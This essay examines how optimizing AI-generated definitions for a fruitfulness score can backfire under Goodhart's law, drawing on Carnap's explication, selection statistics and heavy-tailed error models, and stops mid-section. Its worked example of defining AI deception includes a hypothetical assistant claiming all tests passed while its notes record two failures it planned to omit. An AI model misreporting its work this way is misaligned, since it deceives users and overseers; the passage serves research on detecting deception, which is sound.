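# How optimizing definitions for a fruitfulness score can make them worse

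## Definitions, fruitfulness scores and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize for it. It applies to definitions once people score them. An AI system can write many candidate definitions of a research concept, and a score can determine which ones are kept. The score is meant to track how much a definition helps inquiry, which philosophers call its fruitfulness. If the search optimizes for the score strongly enough, the definitions it keeps can get worse while their scores keep improving.

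Automated research has made this a practical matter. AI systems now produce conjectures, lemmas and research ideas faster than anyone can read them, and Gangloff argues in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) that selection becomes the bottleneck. Definitions seem to be a particular weak spot. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) describes an expert review of mathematics written semi-autonomously by an AI agent in a computer-checked proof language. The agent introduced 62 definitions, and the reviewers found only one done correctly. The other 61 were of little use for future work. The correct one filled a gap in the existing library, had a name that described the object, and came with enough supporting lemmas that later proofs could use it without unpacking it.

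### Reporting, stipulating, explicating

Definitions differ in what makes them good. A dictionary entry reports how people already use a word, which makes it a reportive definition in the terms of Brun (2015), *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*. It is true if the defining phrase and the word cover the same things, and false otherwise. A stipulative definition expresses a decision to use a term in a certain way. When the mathematician David Hilbert introduced "ring" for a structure in algebra, his definition could not be false, because it did not report an existing use. Other mathematicians could only judge whether the new use was useful.

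Researchers usually want a clearer concept, even if it means changing some of a word's old use. In 2006, after astronomers had found several objects much like the nine accepted planets, the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This excluded Pluto and kept the other eight. The union deliberately gave up some of the old use of the word, but kept most of it and got a much clearer concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives this as a simple and largely unproblematic case of explication.

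The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves some theoretical purpose better. He set out the method most fully in a 1950 book on probability. He called the old concept the explicandum and the new one the explicatum. One of his stock examples is the everyday concept of fish, which once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap labelled *piscis*, for cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life, though the old concept could remain in everyday use.

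Philosophers disagree about how explication relates to the other two kinds of definition. Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, places it between dictionary definition, which must preserve meaning, and stipulation, which need not. Brun thinks it is a mistake to call explication a compromise between the two. A definition has two parts, the term and the phrase that defines it, while an explication has three: the old concept, the new concept, and a characterization of the new one. The definition inside an explication is purely stipulative, and the similarity that matters is between the old and new concepts, not between the two sides of the definition.

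A score computed from a definition's wording alone leaves out the old concept and what people used it for. The same wording can be a good explication for one purpose and a bad one for another.

### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap judged an explicatum by its similarity to the explicandum, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity. His example of warmth shows what each amounts to. People first sorted things into hot, warm and cold, he supposed, then learned to compare them with "warmer" and "colder", and only with the rise of science came to assign numbers, as temperatures. (Carnap had little evidence for the earliest stage, though Justus notes that later historical work on thermometry fits the picture rather well.)

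Similarity requires that people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, but Carnap allowed considerable differences. An object whose temperature has stayed constant can feel warmer to somebody at noon than at midnight because their body has changed. Carnap observed that in such cases we have become used to letting the scientific concept overrule the older one. Exactness requires explicit rules of use that connect the concept to a system of other concepts, as the rules for reading a thermometer do. Fruitfulness depends on what people can state using the concept. Physicists can use temperature to state general laws that comparisons of warmth would not support. Simplicity covers the form of both the definition and those laws. Carnap ranked it lowest, using it only to decide between explicata that do about equally well on the other three criteria.

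All four criteria are matters of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, stresses that he did not offer them as a complete list or as necessary and sufficient conditions. An explicandum can have several acceptable explicata, and which is better depends on the purpose. The criteria can also conflict. Carnap thought that some psychological concepts might have no adequate quantitative version, in which case forcing numbers on them would make them more precise but less fruitful.

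### What fruitfulness is

Carnap calls a concept fruitful if it is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements". These are empirical laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one. Zoologists replaced *fish* (things that live in water) with *piscis* (cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates with gills) because they found that members of the second group have far more other properties in common, so more universal statements are true of them.

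Under this gloss, fruitfulness could be scored by counting universal statements, which is easy to automate but also easy to inflate. Carnap did not explain how to tell when two statements are distinct, and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, trivial modifications can replicate any universal statement endlessly. For example, "all *piscis* have gills" can become "all *piscis* that weigh more than a gram have gills", and so on for every weight. The second statement adds one to the count even though nobody learns anything from it.

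Brun's account of fruitfulness draws on Carnap's later, more pragmatic replies to critics. The number of generalizations is one theoretical virtue among several, including precision, measurability, scope and explanatory power, and does not automatically outweigh the others. Which virtues count, and how much, depends on what the concept is for. Brun therefore proposes a procedure that begins by identifying which use of the old term is at issue, what theory the new concept will belong to, and what purpose it will serve there. The next step is to write down conditions of adequacy, including clear cases that the new concept must cover or exclude. The last two steps are to introduce the new concept, called the explicatum, and assess it against those conditions.

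His worked example is the hardness scale of the mineralogist Friedrich Mohs, on which one mineral is harder than another if it leaves a visible scratch on it. The scale's purpose is to help people identify minerals robustly and with little equipment. Scope matters a great deal because the scale has to cover all minerals, while precision matters less and explanatory power not at all. The scale has flaws (some minerals resist scratching more in one direction than in another), but it serves its purpose very well. An engineer who needs to know how far a steel beam will bend needs a different measure.

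Ecologists' attempts to define ecosystem stability, discussed by Justus, illustrate the same point with more at stake. One definition, from the mathematics of dynamic systems, says that a community with equilibrium state *x\** is stable if and only if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that, whenever the community starts within δ of *x\**, it stays within ε of *x\** at all later times. Another defines a community's stability as the average total biomass of its species divided by the standard deviation of that total over the period of study. Both definitions are exact. The first gives theorists many theorems and methods for analysing models, but accurate models of real ecosystems are usually unavailable, and checking the condition in the field would strictly require watching forever. The second can be calculated from field data but lacks those theorems. The question of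 which is more fruitful has no answer unless a purpose is specified.

The purpose-relative reading has become common. Willard Van Orman Quine had already proposed judging an explicatum by whether it performs the functions that made the old concept worth having, and Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, describes explication roughly as replacing a concept with a similar but more theoretically useful one. Some philosophers add that other people must take up a concept before it can count as fruitful, which raises further problems. Brun holds that his last step, the assessment, cannot be done mechanically, because criteria such as simplicity are themselves inexact, there is no effective procedure for telling how well a definition meets them, and there is usually no exact and non-arbitrary way to weight them. A fruitfulness score replaces the judgement Brun asks for with a mechanical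 procedure, though it may still be useful in the way exam marks are.

### The optimizing loop

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes most optimization as looking for a high-scoring option, given a space of options and a function that scores them. Here the options are definitions, and the following loop searches among them.

1. A generator, the AI system that writes the definitions, receives a concept, a purpose and perhaps a first attempt.
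2. It produces candidates, from a handful to many thousands.
3. Each candidate receives a fruitfulness score.
4. The scores feed back. The loop may select, keeping the top scorer and discarding the rest. It may revise, sending the best candidates back to the generator for changes that could raise their scores. Or it may train the generator, adjusting its internal parameters so that high-scoring definitions become more likely next time.
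5. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out or the score stops rising.

Optimization pressure is how hard selection or training pushes the score up. Picking the better of two drafts exerts very little pressure, while picking the best of ten thousand, or training on the score for many steps, exerts a lot.

Researchers have already built the parts of a system that optimizes definitions for a score. The pipeline in *MathlibLemma* (2026) prompts a language model to propose lemmas missing from a mathematical library, then has a model judge whether each one is correct before any attempt to prove it. The judge ignores syntax errors, which a later stage can repair, so that good mathematics isn't discarded. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) is the closest example for definitions. It started from a philosopher's short definitions of 20 concepts, such as friend, game and lying.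 One instance of a language model produced a counterexample and another repaired the definition, for up to 50 rounds. A model then rated sampled definitions from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for conciseness. These ratings were used only to measure the results, but it would take little work to use them to guide the repairs as well.

Three kinds of score could close the loop, and Gangloff's study of theorems has an example of each. Structural measures depend on the item itself and what it builds on. Examples are the length of a statement, the ratio of proof length to statement length, and the height of the tree of earlier results beneath a theorem. For a definition, one might count its clauses or the other concepts it connects. Such measures are easy to compute and available immediately. Counts of use record what happens later, such as how many subsequent proofs rely on a theorem or how many papers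 and experiments use a concept. Carnap's tally of laws is also a count of use. These counts are closer to what fruitfulness means, but they take time to accumulate. Judges' ratings come from a person or, increasingly, a language model, usually working from a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Gangloff had a language model rate how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem.

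*Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026), which deals with turning informal definitions into computer-checkable ones, uses a model judge to predict whether a definition will be compatible with statements that come later in the theory. This rating substitutes for a count of the definition's later uses, which does not exist yet and would itself be only a proxy for the definition's value. How closely any of these scores tracks real value is an empirical question. Gangloff thinks that each of the single measures in current systems, structural or otherwise, captures part of what matters but has obvious counterexamples when used alone.

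### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people use it to control something. The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, came later and is much broader. It covers several mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them. The paper uses the terms "goal" and "metric", which this report replaces with "target" and "proxy". Here the target is fruitfulness and the proxy is the fruitfulness score.

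Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. Write

proxy = target + error.

A candidate definition with a very high score is probably quite fruitful, but its score probably also includes an error in its favor. Selecting for the score therefore also selects for luck, and the winner is predictably less fruitful than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most basic variant of Goodhart's law and as unavoidable, since every inexact measure produces it.

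Extremal Goodhart happens when the search goes beyond the range in which anyone has checked the score. Suppose that among definitions of ten to forty words, the longer ones tend to be more accurate. This doesn't show that the same is true of definitions of four hundred words. The relation between length and accuracy may be an approximation that holds only in the ordinary range. Or the relation may change past some point, just as an instrument that measures wind speed can become inaccurate in winds stronger than it was designed for.

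Causal Goodhart occurs when someone increases a feature that correlates with the target but does not cause it. For example, high marks correlate with learning, but changing students' marks does not help them learn more. Similarly, mature scientific definitions may contain a lot of notation because specialists have spent years refining them, but adding notation to a new definition does not refine it.

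In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims exploits the proxy. The agent may know which measure will decide the outcome and prepare for it, like a researcher who words a definition so that a favoured theory scores higher. The incentive may also create the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly legendary, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Training a generator on a score resembles the cobra bounty because the reward shapes what the generator goes on to produce, which can happen without any ill will.

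Different steps of the loop can produce different variants of Goodhart's law. Selecting among finished candidates is enough for the regressional and extremal variants. Rewriting a candidate to raise some feature is an intervention, which makes the causal variant possible. If training produces a generator whose outputs systematically exploit the score, the adversarial variant applies as well. This is a rough guide, since the candidates may already come from a generator shaped by earlier training.

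The variants describe different causes, which Manheim and Garrabrant note often occur together. A bloated definition may have won partly through a lucky rating. It may also be far longer than any definition used to test the judge, and come from a generator that training had pushed towards length. The distinction matters when repairing the loop, because a second, independent rating removes much of the luck but doesn't correct a judge that favours length every time.

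### When a falling-off counts as a failure

Using a proxy normally involves some loss, so we need to distinguish an imperfect score from a harmful one. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses "proxy failure" for cases where true value eventually falls as the proxy is pushed towards its maximum. He gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. At first research improves. Then the staff start to sacrifice qualities the count leaves out, such as significance and originality, and end up publishing many variations of the same paper.

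In a simple model of Neth's, whether optimizing a proxy leaves someone worse off depends on where they start. Two things, *x* and *y*, matter equally, so true value is *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources impose the constraint 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best attainable state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. If the proxy measures only *x*, maximizing it leads to *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0. Someone who started at (3, 3) loses about 1.75 in total value, while someone who started at (2, 2) gains about 0.25 but still ends far below the best attainable total. Neth therefore distinguishes loss relative to the ideal from loss relative to the status quo. Under the model's assumptions, maximizing the proxy always eventually drives the unmeasured feature to its minimum.

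Definitions face trade-offs. For instance, widening what a definition covers tends to reduce what one can infer when it applies. Optimizing for a score that rewards only coverage will therefore tend to produce definitions that support fewer inferences.

For definitions, the workable criterion is slightly broader than Neth's. A Goodhart failure occurs when the score rises while the definition's usefulness for its stated purpose falls, stalls or barely improves. Stalling counts because the people who run the loop will take a rising score as progress when they may be using computation, and perhaps accepting longer, stranger definitions, for no benefit. A gap between score and usefulness is not a failure by itself. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, where the errors are normally distributed, harder selection still raises the expected value of the target, though by less than it raises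 the score. The top-scoring definition is then likely to be less useful than its score suggests, but it is still the best choice in expectation.

Applying the criterion requires two steps that an optimization loop does not include on its own. Someone has to state the purpose before the optimization starts, since otherwise any result can be called useful afterwards. Someone also has to measure usefulness without relying on the score.

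### An invented example: deception by an AI assistant

In this hypothetical example, researchers have a large log of an AI assistant's work, including its answers to users, its working notes and the results of the tools it ran. Many of the answers were false. The researchers want to sort these into deceptive answers and merely mistaken ones, because the two need different remedies. To do this, they set up a loop to write a definition of "deception by an AI assistant".

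Brun's first step already narrows things down. The explicandum is deception as an act towards somebody, not the sense in which a puzzle can be deceptively simple. The new concept has to apply on the strength of what a log contains. And there are clear cases for it to get right, one of each sort at least. A sound starting definition might run:

> An answer by an AI assistant is deceptive if and only if it presents as true a claim that the assistant treats as false elsewhere in the same log, in a setting where the user is likely to believe it. The assistant treats a claim as false if its notes or actions rely on the opposite.

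An assistant is being deceptive if it tells a user that all the software tests passed while its notes list two failures and a plan to leave them out. It is mistaken if it gives the wrong year for a treaty and its notes have the same wrong year. It is neither if the user asks for a short story in which the treaty is signed a century early and the assistant writes one, since nobody is likely to believe the story's date.

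Drucker and Mahowald's starting definition of lying is "to say something when you don't believe it's true", which makes anyone who guesses aloud a liar. Conditions in later versions included that the speaker believes the claim to be false, that the speaker intends to deceive, and that the context is one of assertion. The invented definition has rough counterparts for the belief and the context, but not for the intention, because a log holds no direct record of intent. Many people would say that deception requires intent, so the definition gives up some similarity to gain exactness, the sort of trade Carnap allowed.

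The definition also has a hard case. Suppose the log contains the output with the two failed tests, but the notes never mention it and nothing the assistant did afterwards depended on it. The definition classifies the false report as a mistake, though a researcher could reasonably suspect it wasn't one. When a log contains no working notes at all, the definition will classify nearly everything as a mistake. Better records would help with this, but adding clauses to the definition probably wouldn't.

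A definition is useful here if researchers who apply it sort an assistant's answers correctly. They can check this without a fruitfulness score by running test sessions. In some sessions they instruct the assistant to conceal a particular fact from the user. In others they give it false information, which it unknowingly passes on. Because they know which answers are deceptive and which are honest mistakes, they can count how many the definition classifies correctly. Staged deception may differ from deception that arises unprompted, so a good result is evidence but not a guarantee that the definition is useful. The count does not depend on how the definition reads, how general it sounds or how highly a judge rates it, and the optimization loop must never have access to it.

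## Picking the best-scoring definition when the score is weak evidence

Suppose the loop writes a thousand rewordings of the starting definition of deception, and researchers would sort the assistant's answers equally well with any of them. A judge rates each one out of 100. The ratings average 60 but vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 5 points, because the judge notices different things each time. If this variation is normally distributed, the best of ten rewordings will score about 68 on average, and the best of the thousand about 76. The top-scoring definition is no more useful than the starting one, so the extra 16 points are error.

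This is purely regressional Goodhart. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, a name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). It arises even when each estimate is unbiased.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in loops much like the one described here. Language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test items. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 items not used for selection. When the loop selected on 16 items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

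Choosing the top scorer is legitimate, and it does no harm in the example of the thousand rewordings, but treating the 76 as progress is a mistake. Luck can do damage in a loop that keeps revising a definition, because most revisions may be bad. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's experiments improved on the current instruction. If a revision makes a definition one point worse and the error in the measured change has a standard deviation of one point, the revision will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of about half a point. A loop that accepts every apparent gain could therefore make the definition steadily worse while its log shows only improvements. Hu and Tang derive this result for a simplified loop in which every proposal is slightly harmful. They saw such a decline in exploratory runs, but it did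 not recur in their preregistered runs.

### How well scores pick out good definitions

The problem is more serious when the errors are large compared with the real differences between candidates. Gangloff provides a measurement for mathematics. His main source is Mathlib, a large collaborative library for the proof checker Lean. Many of its files open with documentation in which contributors list the main results and definitions. He treated being listed as a sign that mathematicians valued an item, and tested how well different scores picked out the listed items.

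He measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random listed item above a random unlisted one from the same branch of mathematics (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). He tested structural features, later use and a judge's ratings. The structural score combined features known in advance, including how improbable a statement is under a language model. He fitted its weights on some files and tested them on others. The judge, a language model, rated items from 0 to 9 without seeing their names.

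| Score | AUROC for main theorems | AUROC for main definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Features known in advance | 0.783 | 0.609 |
| Language-model judge | 0.759 | 0.549 |
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.677 |

In the theorems column, the features known in advance do best, and adding later use doesn't improve on them. In the definitions column, later use does best, and the judge is only slightly better than a coin toss. When Gangloff applied the weights learned on theorems to definitions without changing them, he got 0.522. He also tried to predict, from the library as it stood in July 2024, which of its definitions people would use most about two years later. Once he knew how much people already used a definition, its form added nothing to the prediction.

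If theorems are any guide, disagreement about taste does not seem to explain this. Gangloff compared three groups who single out theorems: contributors who list main results, curators of lists of famous theorems, and people who give theorems names. A single set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal of each group's own weights. Gangloff detected no tastes specific to a branch of mathematics, and found that individual authors' own tastes were stable but small. So mathematicians share something like a common standard for theorems, and a score can partly capture it before anyone uses the result. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value a theorem for what it contains, but value a definition for what it enables them to do.

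Gangloff's counterexamples show that single measures can mislead even for theorems. The ratio of proof length to statement length ranks a routine computation with a long proof above Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which has a proof of a few lines. A novelty score gives no credit to a reformulation that shortens many proofs but adds no new fact, while it gives credit to a dull generalization whose proof is a routine adaptation.

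Another of his tests is closer to an optimizing loop's task of choosing among close variants. He had a language model write specializations, generalizations and other alterations of theorems that mathematicians had singled out, and kept those that a prover could prove. The judge ranked the original first in 34% of the groups, compared with 21% expected by chance. Weights fitted specifically to this task did better, but most of their advantage came from the surrounding text of the file, which its authors had written to lead up to the original. Without that text, the fitted weights ranked the original first in 33% of the groups.

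Flaws in the labels may explain some of the shortfall for definitions. Contributors follow local habits when they document a file, and they may list something because it is easy to present. A useful definition that nobody listed counts as ordinary. Gangloff notes that if these flaws are unrelated to the features, his figures understate how well the features track real value. His judge was also an open model from 2024, and a newer one might do better. Mathlib covers mostly undergraduate and classical graduate mathematics, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how a score would perform on definitions of deception.

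### What a weak score does to a shortlist

An AUROC describes the whole ranking, whereas a loop keeps only the top of it. Getting from one to the other requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. Assume that main and ordinary definitions both have normally distributed scores with the same variance, and that the main ones score higher by *d* standard deviations on average. Then

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

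where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The judge's 0.549 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.17, the advance features' 0.609 to 0.39, and later use's 0.677 to 0.65.

Mathlib has 43,306 definitions written by people, of which 2,735 (6%) are main definitions and the rest are ordinary. If we set each score's cutoff so that 1% of the ordinary definitions pass, about 406 of them pass whichever score we use. The scores differ in how many main definitions also pass.

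| Score | Main definitions that pass | Their share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27 | 6% |
| Language-model judge | 43 | 10% |
| Features known in advance | 72 | 15% |
| Later use | 128 | 24% |

About nine in ten of the definitions on the judge's shortlist would be ordinary. Even if a stricter cut let through only one in a thousand ordinary definitions, the share of shortlisted definitions that aren't ordinary would rise only to about 11% for the judge and about 33% for later use. If the advance features worked as well for definitions as they do for theorems, that share would already be 43% at the original 1% cut.

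These figures treat an average over branches of mathematics as if it held for the whole library. They also depend on the normal assumption, which matters most at the top of the ranking, where a real score with the same AUROC could do better or worse. The judge's shortlist is still better than a random one, so a researcher who can keep only a few definitions should use it if nothing else is available. But a place in the top 1% on this score is very weak evidence that a definition is good, and reporting the score as a loop's result will greatly overstate what the loop achieved.

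### Discounting the scores

A natural reply is that everybody knows scores are noisy, so one should simply discount them. Smith and Winkler recommend this themselves and describe the Bayesian version as "disciplined skepticism". If true values average 0 with variance 1, and a score adds an independent normal error with variance σ², then the best estimate of the true value behind a score *s* is

*s*/(1 + σ²).

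Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the average, and the noisiest estimates move the furthest. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, review its use in economics, for instance to estimate how much schools raise their pupils' marks. A school with few pupils may look outstanding by chance, so shrinkage moves its estimate a long way towards the average.

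Shrinkage corrects inflated scores. With 16 selection items, the average measured advantage of Hu and Tang's winning instructions was 5 points off the held-out average. Shrinking the measured advantages, using only information a loop has about its own candidates, brought the average within 0.6 points. However, if all candidates have the same error variance, shrinkage multiplies every score by the same number, so the loop picks the same winner and reports a lower score for it.

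Some definitions are probably harder to score than others, and shrinkage can then change which one we pick. Judges will mostly agree about a plain definition, while an obscure one may strike one reader as profound and another as empty. Suppose half the candidates are clear, with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and half are obscure, with an error standard deviation of 2. Both halves have the same distribution of true values, with mean 0 and variance 1. About 0.4% of the clear candidates score above 3, compared with about 9% of the obscure ones, so about 96% of the candidates above 3 are obscure. The obscure candidates above 3 have a mean true value of only about 0.8, compared with about 2.7 for the clear ones. Picking from the top scores therefore favors obscure definitions, even though the score doesn't reward obscurity and obscure definitions are no worse on average.

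Discounting each score according to its error fixes this. A clear candidate's score is multiplied by 0.8 and an obscure one's by 0.2, so an obscure candidate must score 12 to match a clear one that scores 3. If the researchers keep the same number of candidates but rank them by discounted score, about 96% of the selected candidates are clear, and the mean true value of the selection rises from about 0.9 to about 1.6.

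The repair works only if the researchers know how large each candidate's error is. For a school, they can estimate it from the number of pupils and the spread of their marks. For a definition, they could ask the judge for several ratings, but the spread of those ratings would not reveal errors the judge repeats every time, such as a consistent misreading. If they cannot tell clear candidates from obscure ones and use the average error variance for all of them, every score is multiplied by 0.32, so the ranking stays the same and the obscure candidates still win.

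Ordinary shrinkage also assumes that a candidate's true value is unrelated to how precisely it can be measured. Hull and Kolesár warn that this can fail for schools, since better schools may attract more pupils and so have more precise estimates. With definitions the relation could be reversed, if the most original ones are the hardest to judge. Suppose obscure definitions have an average true value of 2 and clear ones 0, each group with variance 1. A clear definition scores 2 and an obscure one scores 3. Shrinking each towards its own group's average gives 1.6 for the clear one and 2.2 for the obscure one, so the obscure one is the better choice, as it is on the raw scores. A researcher who shrinks both towards the overall average of 1 gets about 1.9 and 1.7, and wrongly picks the clear one. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) makes the general point that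 selecting on wrongly shrunken estimates can be worse than selecting on the raw ones.

Even after correct shrinkage, the estimated true value may be the wrong basis for choosing a definition. In the earlier example, where both groups average 0, a clear definition that scores 1.5 and an obscure one that scores 6 both have an estimated true value of 1.2. But the obscure one has about a 19% chance of a true value above 2, compared with about 4% for the clear one. Researchers who want a dependable definition should prefer the clear one, while those looking for an exceptional concept should prefer the obscure one if they can test several. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) finds that when the aim is to select the top group and precision varies, ranking by the probability of belonging to that group works better than ranking by the estimated value.

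Finally, discounting the winner's score reduces its inflation but adds no information about which of two similar candidates is better. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) gives the example of two language models that succeed on 50.0% and 50.5% of tasks. On a test of 500 tasks, the better model comes out ahead only about 55% of the time. Competing drafts of a definition are often as close as these two models.

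Correcting the scores for shared sampling error can even make the ranking less reliable. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) gives an example in which researchers choose between two proxies by how strongly each varies with the outcome they care about. The proxies score 2.0 and 1.2 before correction. Shared sampling error accounts for 1.0 of the first score and 0.4 of the second, so removing it leaves 1.0 and 0.8. The order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.2, while the uncertainty from the limited number of experiments is about the same. The researchers would need sixteen times as many experiments to get the order right as often as before.

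### When very large errors are common

All these calculations used normally distributed errors, which are almost never very large, so selecting harder keeps improving the result, though slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome can be quite different when large errors are more common. In their model, the proxy is the sum of the target and an independent error, and they study the candidates with the very highest proxy values.

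In one example, the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, selecting for a higher proxy raises the expected target up to a point, after which further selection has no effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart. If the errors follow a power law, so that very large ones are much more common, the expected target rises at first and then drops sharply with further selection, which is called strong Goodhart.

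The explanation lies in how far a candidate tends to overshoot the bar once it has cleared it. Let the bar be *m*, and let the error's probability density fall off as *x*^−β, with β above 3. A candidate with target value *g* needs an error of at least *m* − *g* to pass. With a power law, the larger an error has to be, the further beyond that minimum it tends to go, so for a high bar the expected score of those who pass is

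*m* + (*m* − *g*)/(β − 2).

If *m* is 10 and β is 3.5, the worst possible candidates that pass the bar score 16.7 on average, and the best possible ones score 16. So among the candidates that pass, a higher score is a sign of a worse candidate. If the errors are exponential, candidates that pass exceed the bar by the same amount on average, whatever their quality, so their scores carry no information about which are better.

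As the bar rises further, the score depends almost entirely on the error, and the expected target falls back to what a random pick would give. In this model, strong Goodhart is therefore worse than stopping earlier, but no worse than not selecting at all.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate roughly how strict selection can be before it becomes counterproductive. When errors have thick tails, this can happen if the fraction selected is smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target across all candidates. The threshold is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Keeping the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995, and a loop that picks the best of ten thousand definitions keeps only the top 0.01%. The threshold depends on how the target is distributed. If the target also follows a power law, the harm begins only at much stricter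 selection, and if the target's tail is thicker than the error's, the proxy tracks the target very well among the top scorers. This could apply to definitions if a few concepts are enormously more fruitful than the rest.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the target. With normal distributions and a target that varies more than the error, the proxy and target become uncorrelated among the top candidates, but the target keeps rising. They call this benign Goodhart, and reserve "strong" for cases in which selection drives the target to its minimum. In their example of a strong case, candidates with low target values tend to have the largest errors. As the selection threshold rises, these candidates make up more of the selection, and the expected target falls towards zero, its lowest possible value.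 Definitions could behave like this if people misjudge the worst ones most badly.

A rating from 1 to 5 can be wrong by at most four points, so it cannot produce the unbounded errors in these models, though many candidates may tie for the top score. Such errors can occur with a count that has no upper limit, such as Carnap's count of universal statements, which is easy to inflate.

### Re-scoring the winners

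To find out how much of a winning definition's score was luck, researchers can score it again on evidence that wasn't used to select it. They should also re-score the starting definition and a random sample of rejected candidates. If the winner owed its place to luck, its advantage will shrink or vanish. The new evidence has to be independent, which rules out a second rating from a judge that has seen the first.

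For the deception definition, this takes two checks. New judges rate the winning and starting definitions without knowing which is which, and researchers then apply both definitions to answers from new test sessions. If the winner's advantage disappears with the new judges, the main problem was noise. If the new judges still prefer it but it sorts the answers no better than the starting definition, the researchers should look for one of the other variants of Goodhart's law, because luck in the original ratings doesn't explain the result.

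Scores on fresh items are noisy too. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items, which removed the average bias from the loop's reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Test sessions have the same problem. Suppose the two definitions disagree on 10% of the answers, and the new one is right on 7.5% and the old one on 2.5%, a real gain of 5 points. The standard error of the measured gain is about 4 points with 64 answers, so the gain could easily go unnoticed, and about 1.6 points with 400 answers.

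Re-scoring corrects the report of what the loop achieved, but it may not improve the search. Hu and Tang tried choosing a candidate on half the items and accepting it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better than accepting every apparent improvement. Fresh evidence also loses its value once researchers use it to choose a definition. If the winning definition fails on the new sessions and they rerun the loop until one passes, they will need another set of sessions to check that one.

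## Definitions so general that they exclude nothing

Re-scoring a winner on fresh evidence exposes luck, but it doesn't help when the score rewards the wrong thing every time. Suppose the loop scores each definition of deception by how many answers it catches from a set that researchers know to be deceptive. The generator can raise this score by dropping conditions, and after enough rounds it may arrive at this:

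> An output by an AI assistant is deceptive if and only if it affects somebody's belief.

A definition is vacuously general if it covers every case that researchers want to sort with it. For example, a definition might count an answer as deceptive if it affects what the user believes. This covers every deceptive answer, but also every honest mistake and every correct answer, because telling a user the right year for a treaty affects what the user believes. Researchers therefore learn nothing about an answer from the fact that it is "deceptive" in this sense.

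The mechanism is extremal Goodhart. Among ordinary candidate definitions, those that cover more cases may well be more useful, but a condition that is true of everything covers the most cases of all. Here are invented results for four definitions, each applied to 100 staged deceptions and 100 honest mistakes.

| An answer is deceptive if and only if... | Deceptions caught | Mistakes wrongly included | Answers sorted correctly |
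|---|---|---|---|
| the notes state an intention to mislead the user | 30 | 0 | 65% |
| it meets the starting definition | 80 | 4 | 88% |
| anything in the log conflicts with it | 95 | 50 | 73% |
| it affects somebody's belief | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The second row's definition is better than the first's, since an assistant can deceive a user without saying so in its notes. Widening the definition further keeps raising the score but makes the sorting worse, until the last definition sorts no better than a coin toss. Someone who had tested only the first two definitions would conclude that wider is better. The mismatch between score and sorting isn't caused by noise, so new test sessions would give the same ranking.

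The score goes wrong because it uses only positive examples. In machine learning, a concept is a rule that includes or excludes examples. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* gives an example in which 2, 14 and 8 fit a concept and 3, 23 and 9 don't, so the concept might be "even numbers". Without the numbers that don't fit, the concept could just as well be "all numbers".

### Applicability and comprehensibility

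Programs that invent mathematical concepts have needed measures of generality for decades. One of them is HR, which dates from 1997 and first worked on the algebra of finite groups. It builds new concepts out of old ones, and a weighted sum of several measures determines which concept it develops next. Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, compare it with four other discovery programs. They define the applicability of a condition as the share of the instances in a program's database that satisfy it:

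applicability = positive examples / (positive examples + negative examples).

For the whole numbers from 1 to 100, "*n* is prime" scores 0.25, "*n* is even" scores 0.5, and "*n* = *n*" scores 1, the maximum.

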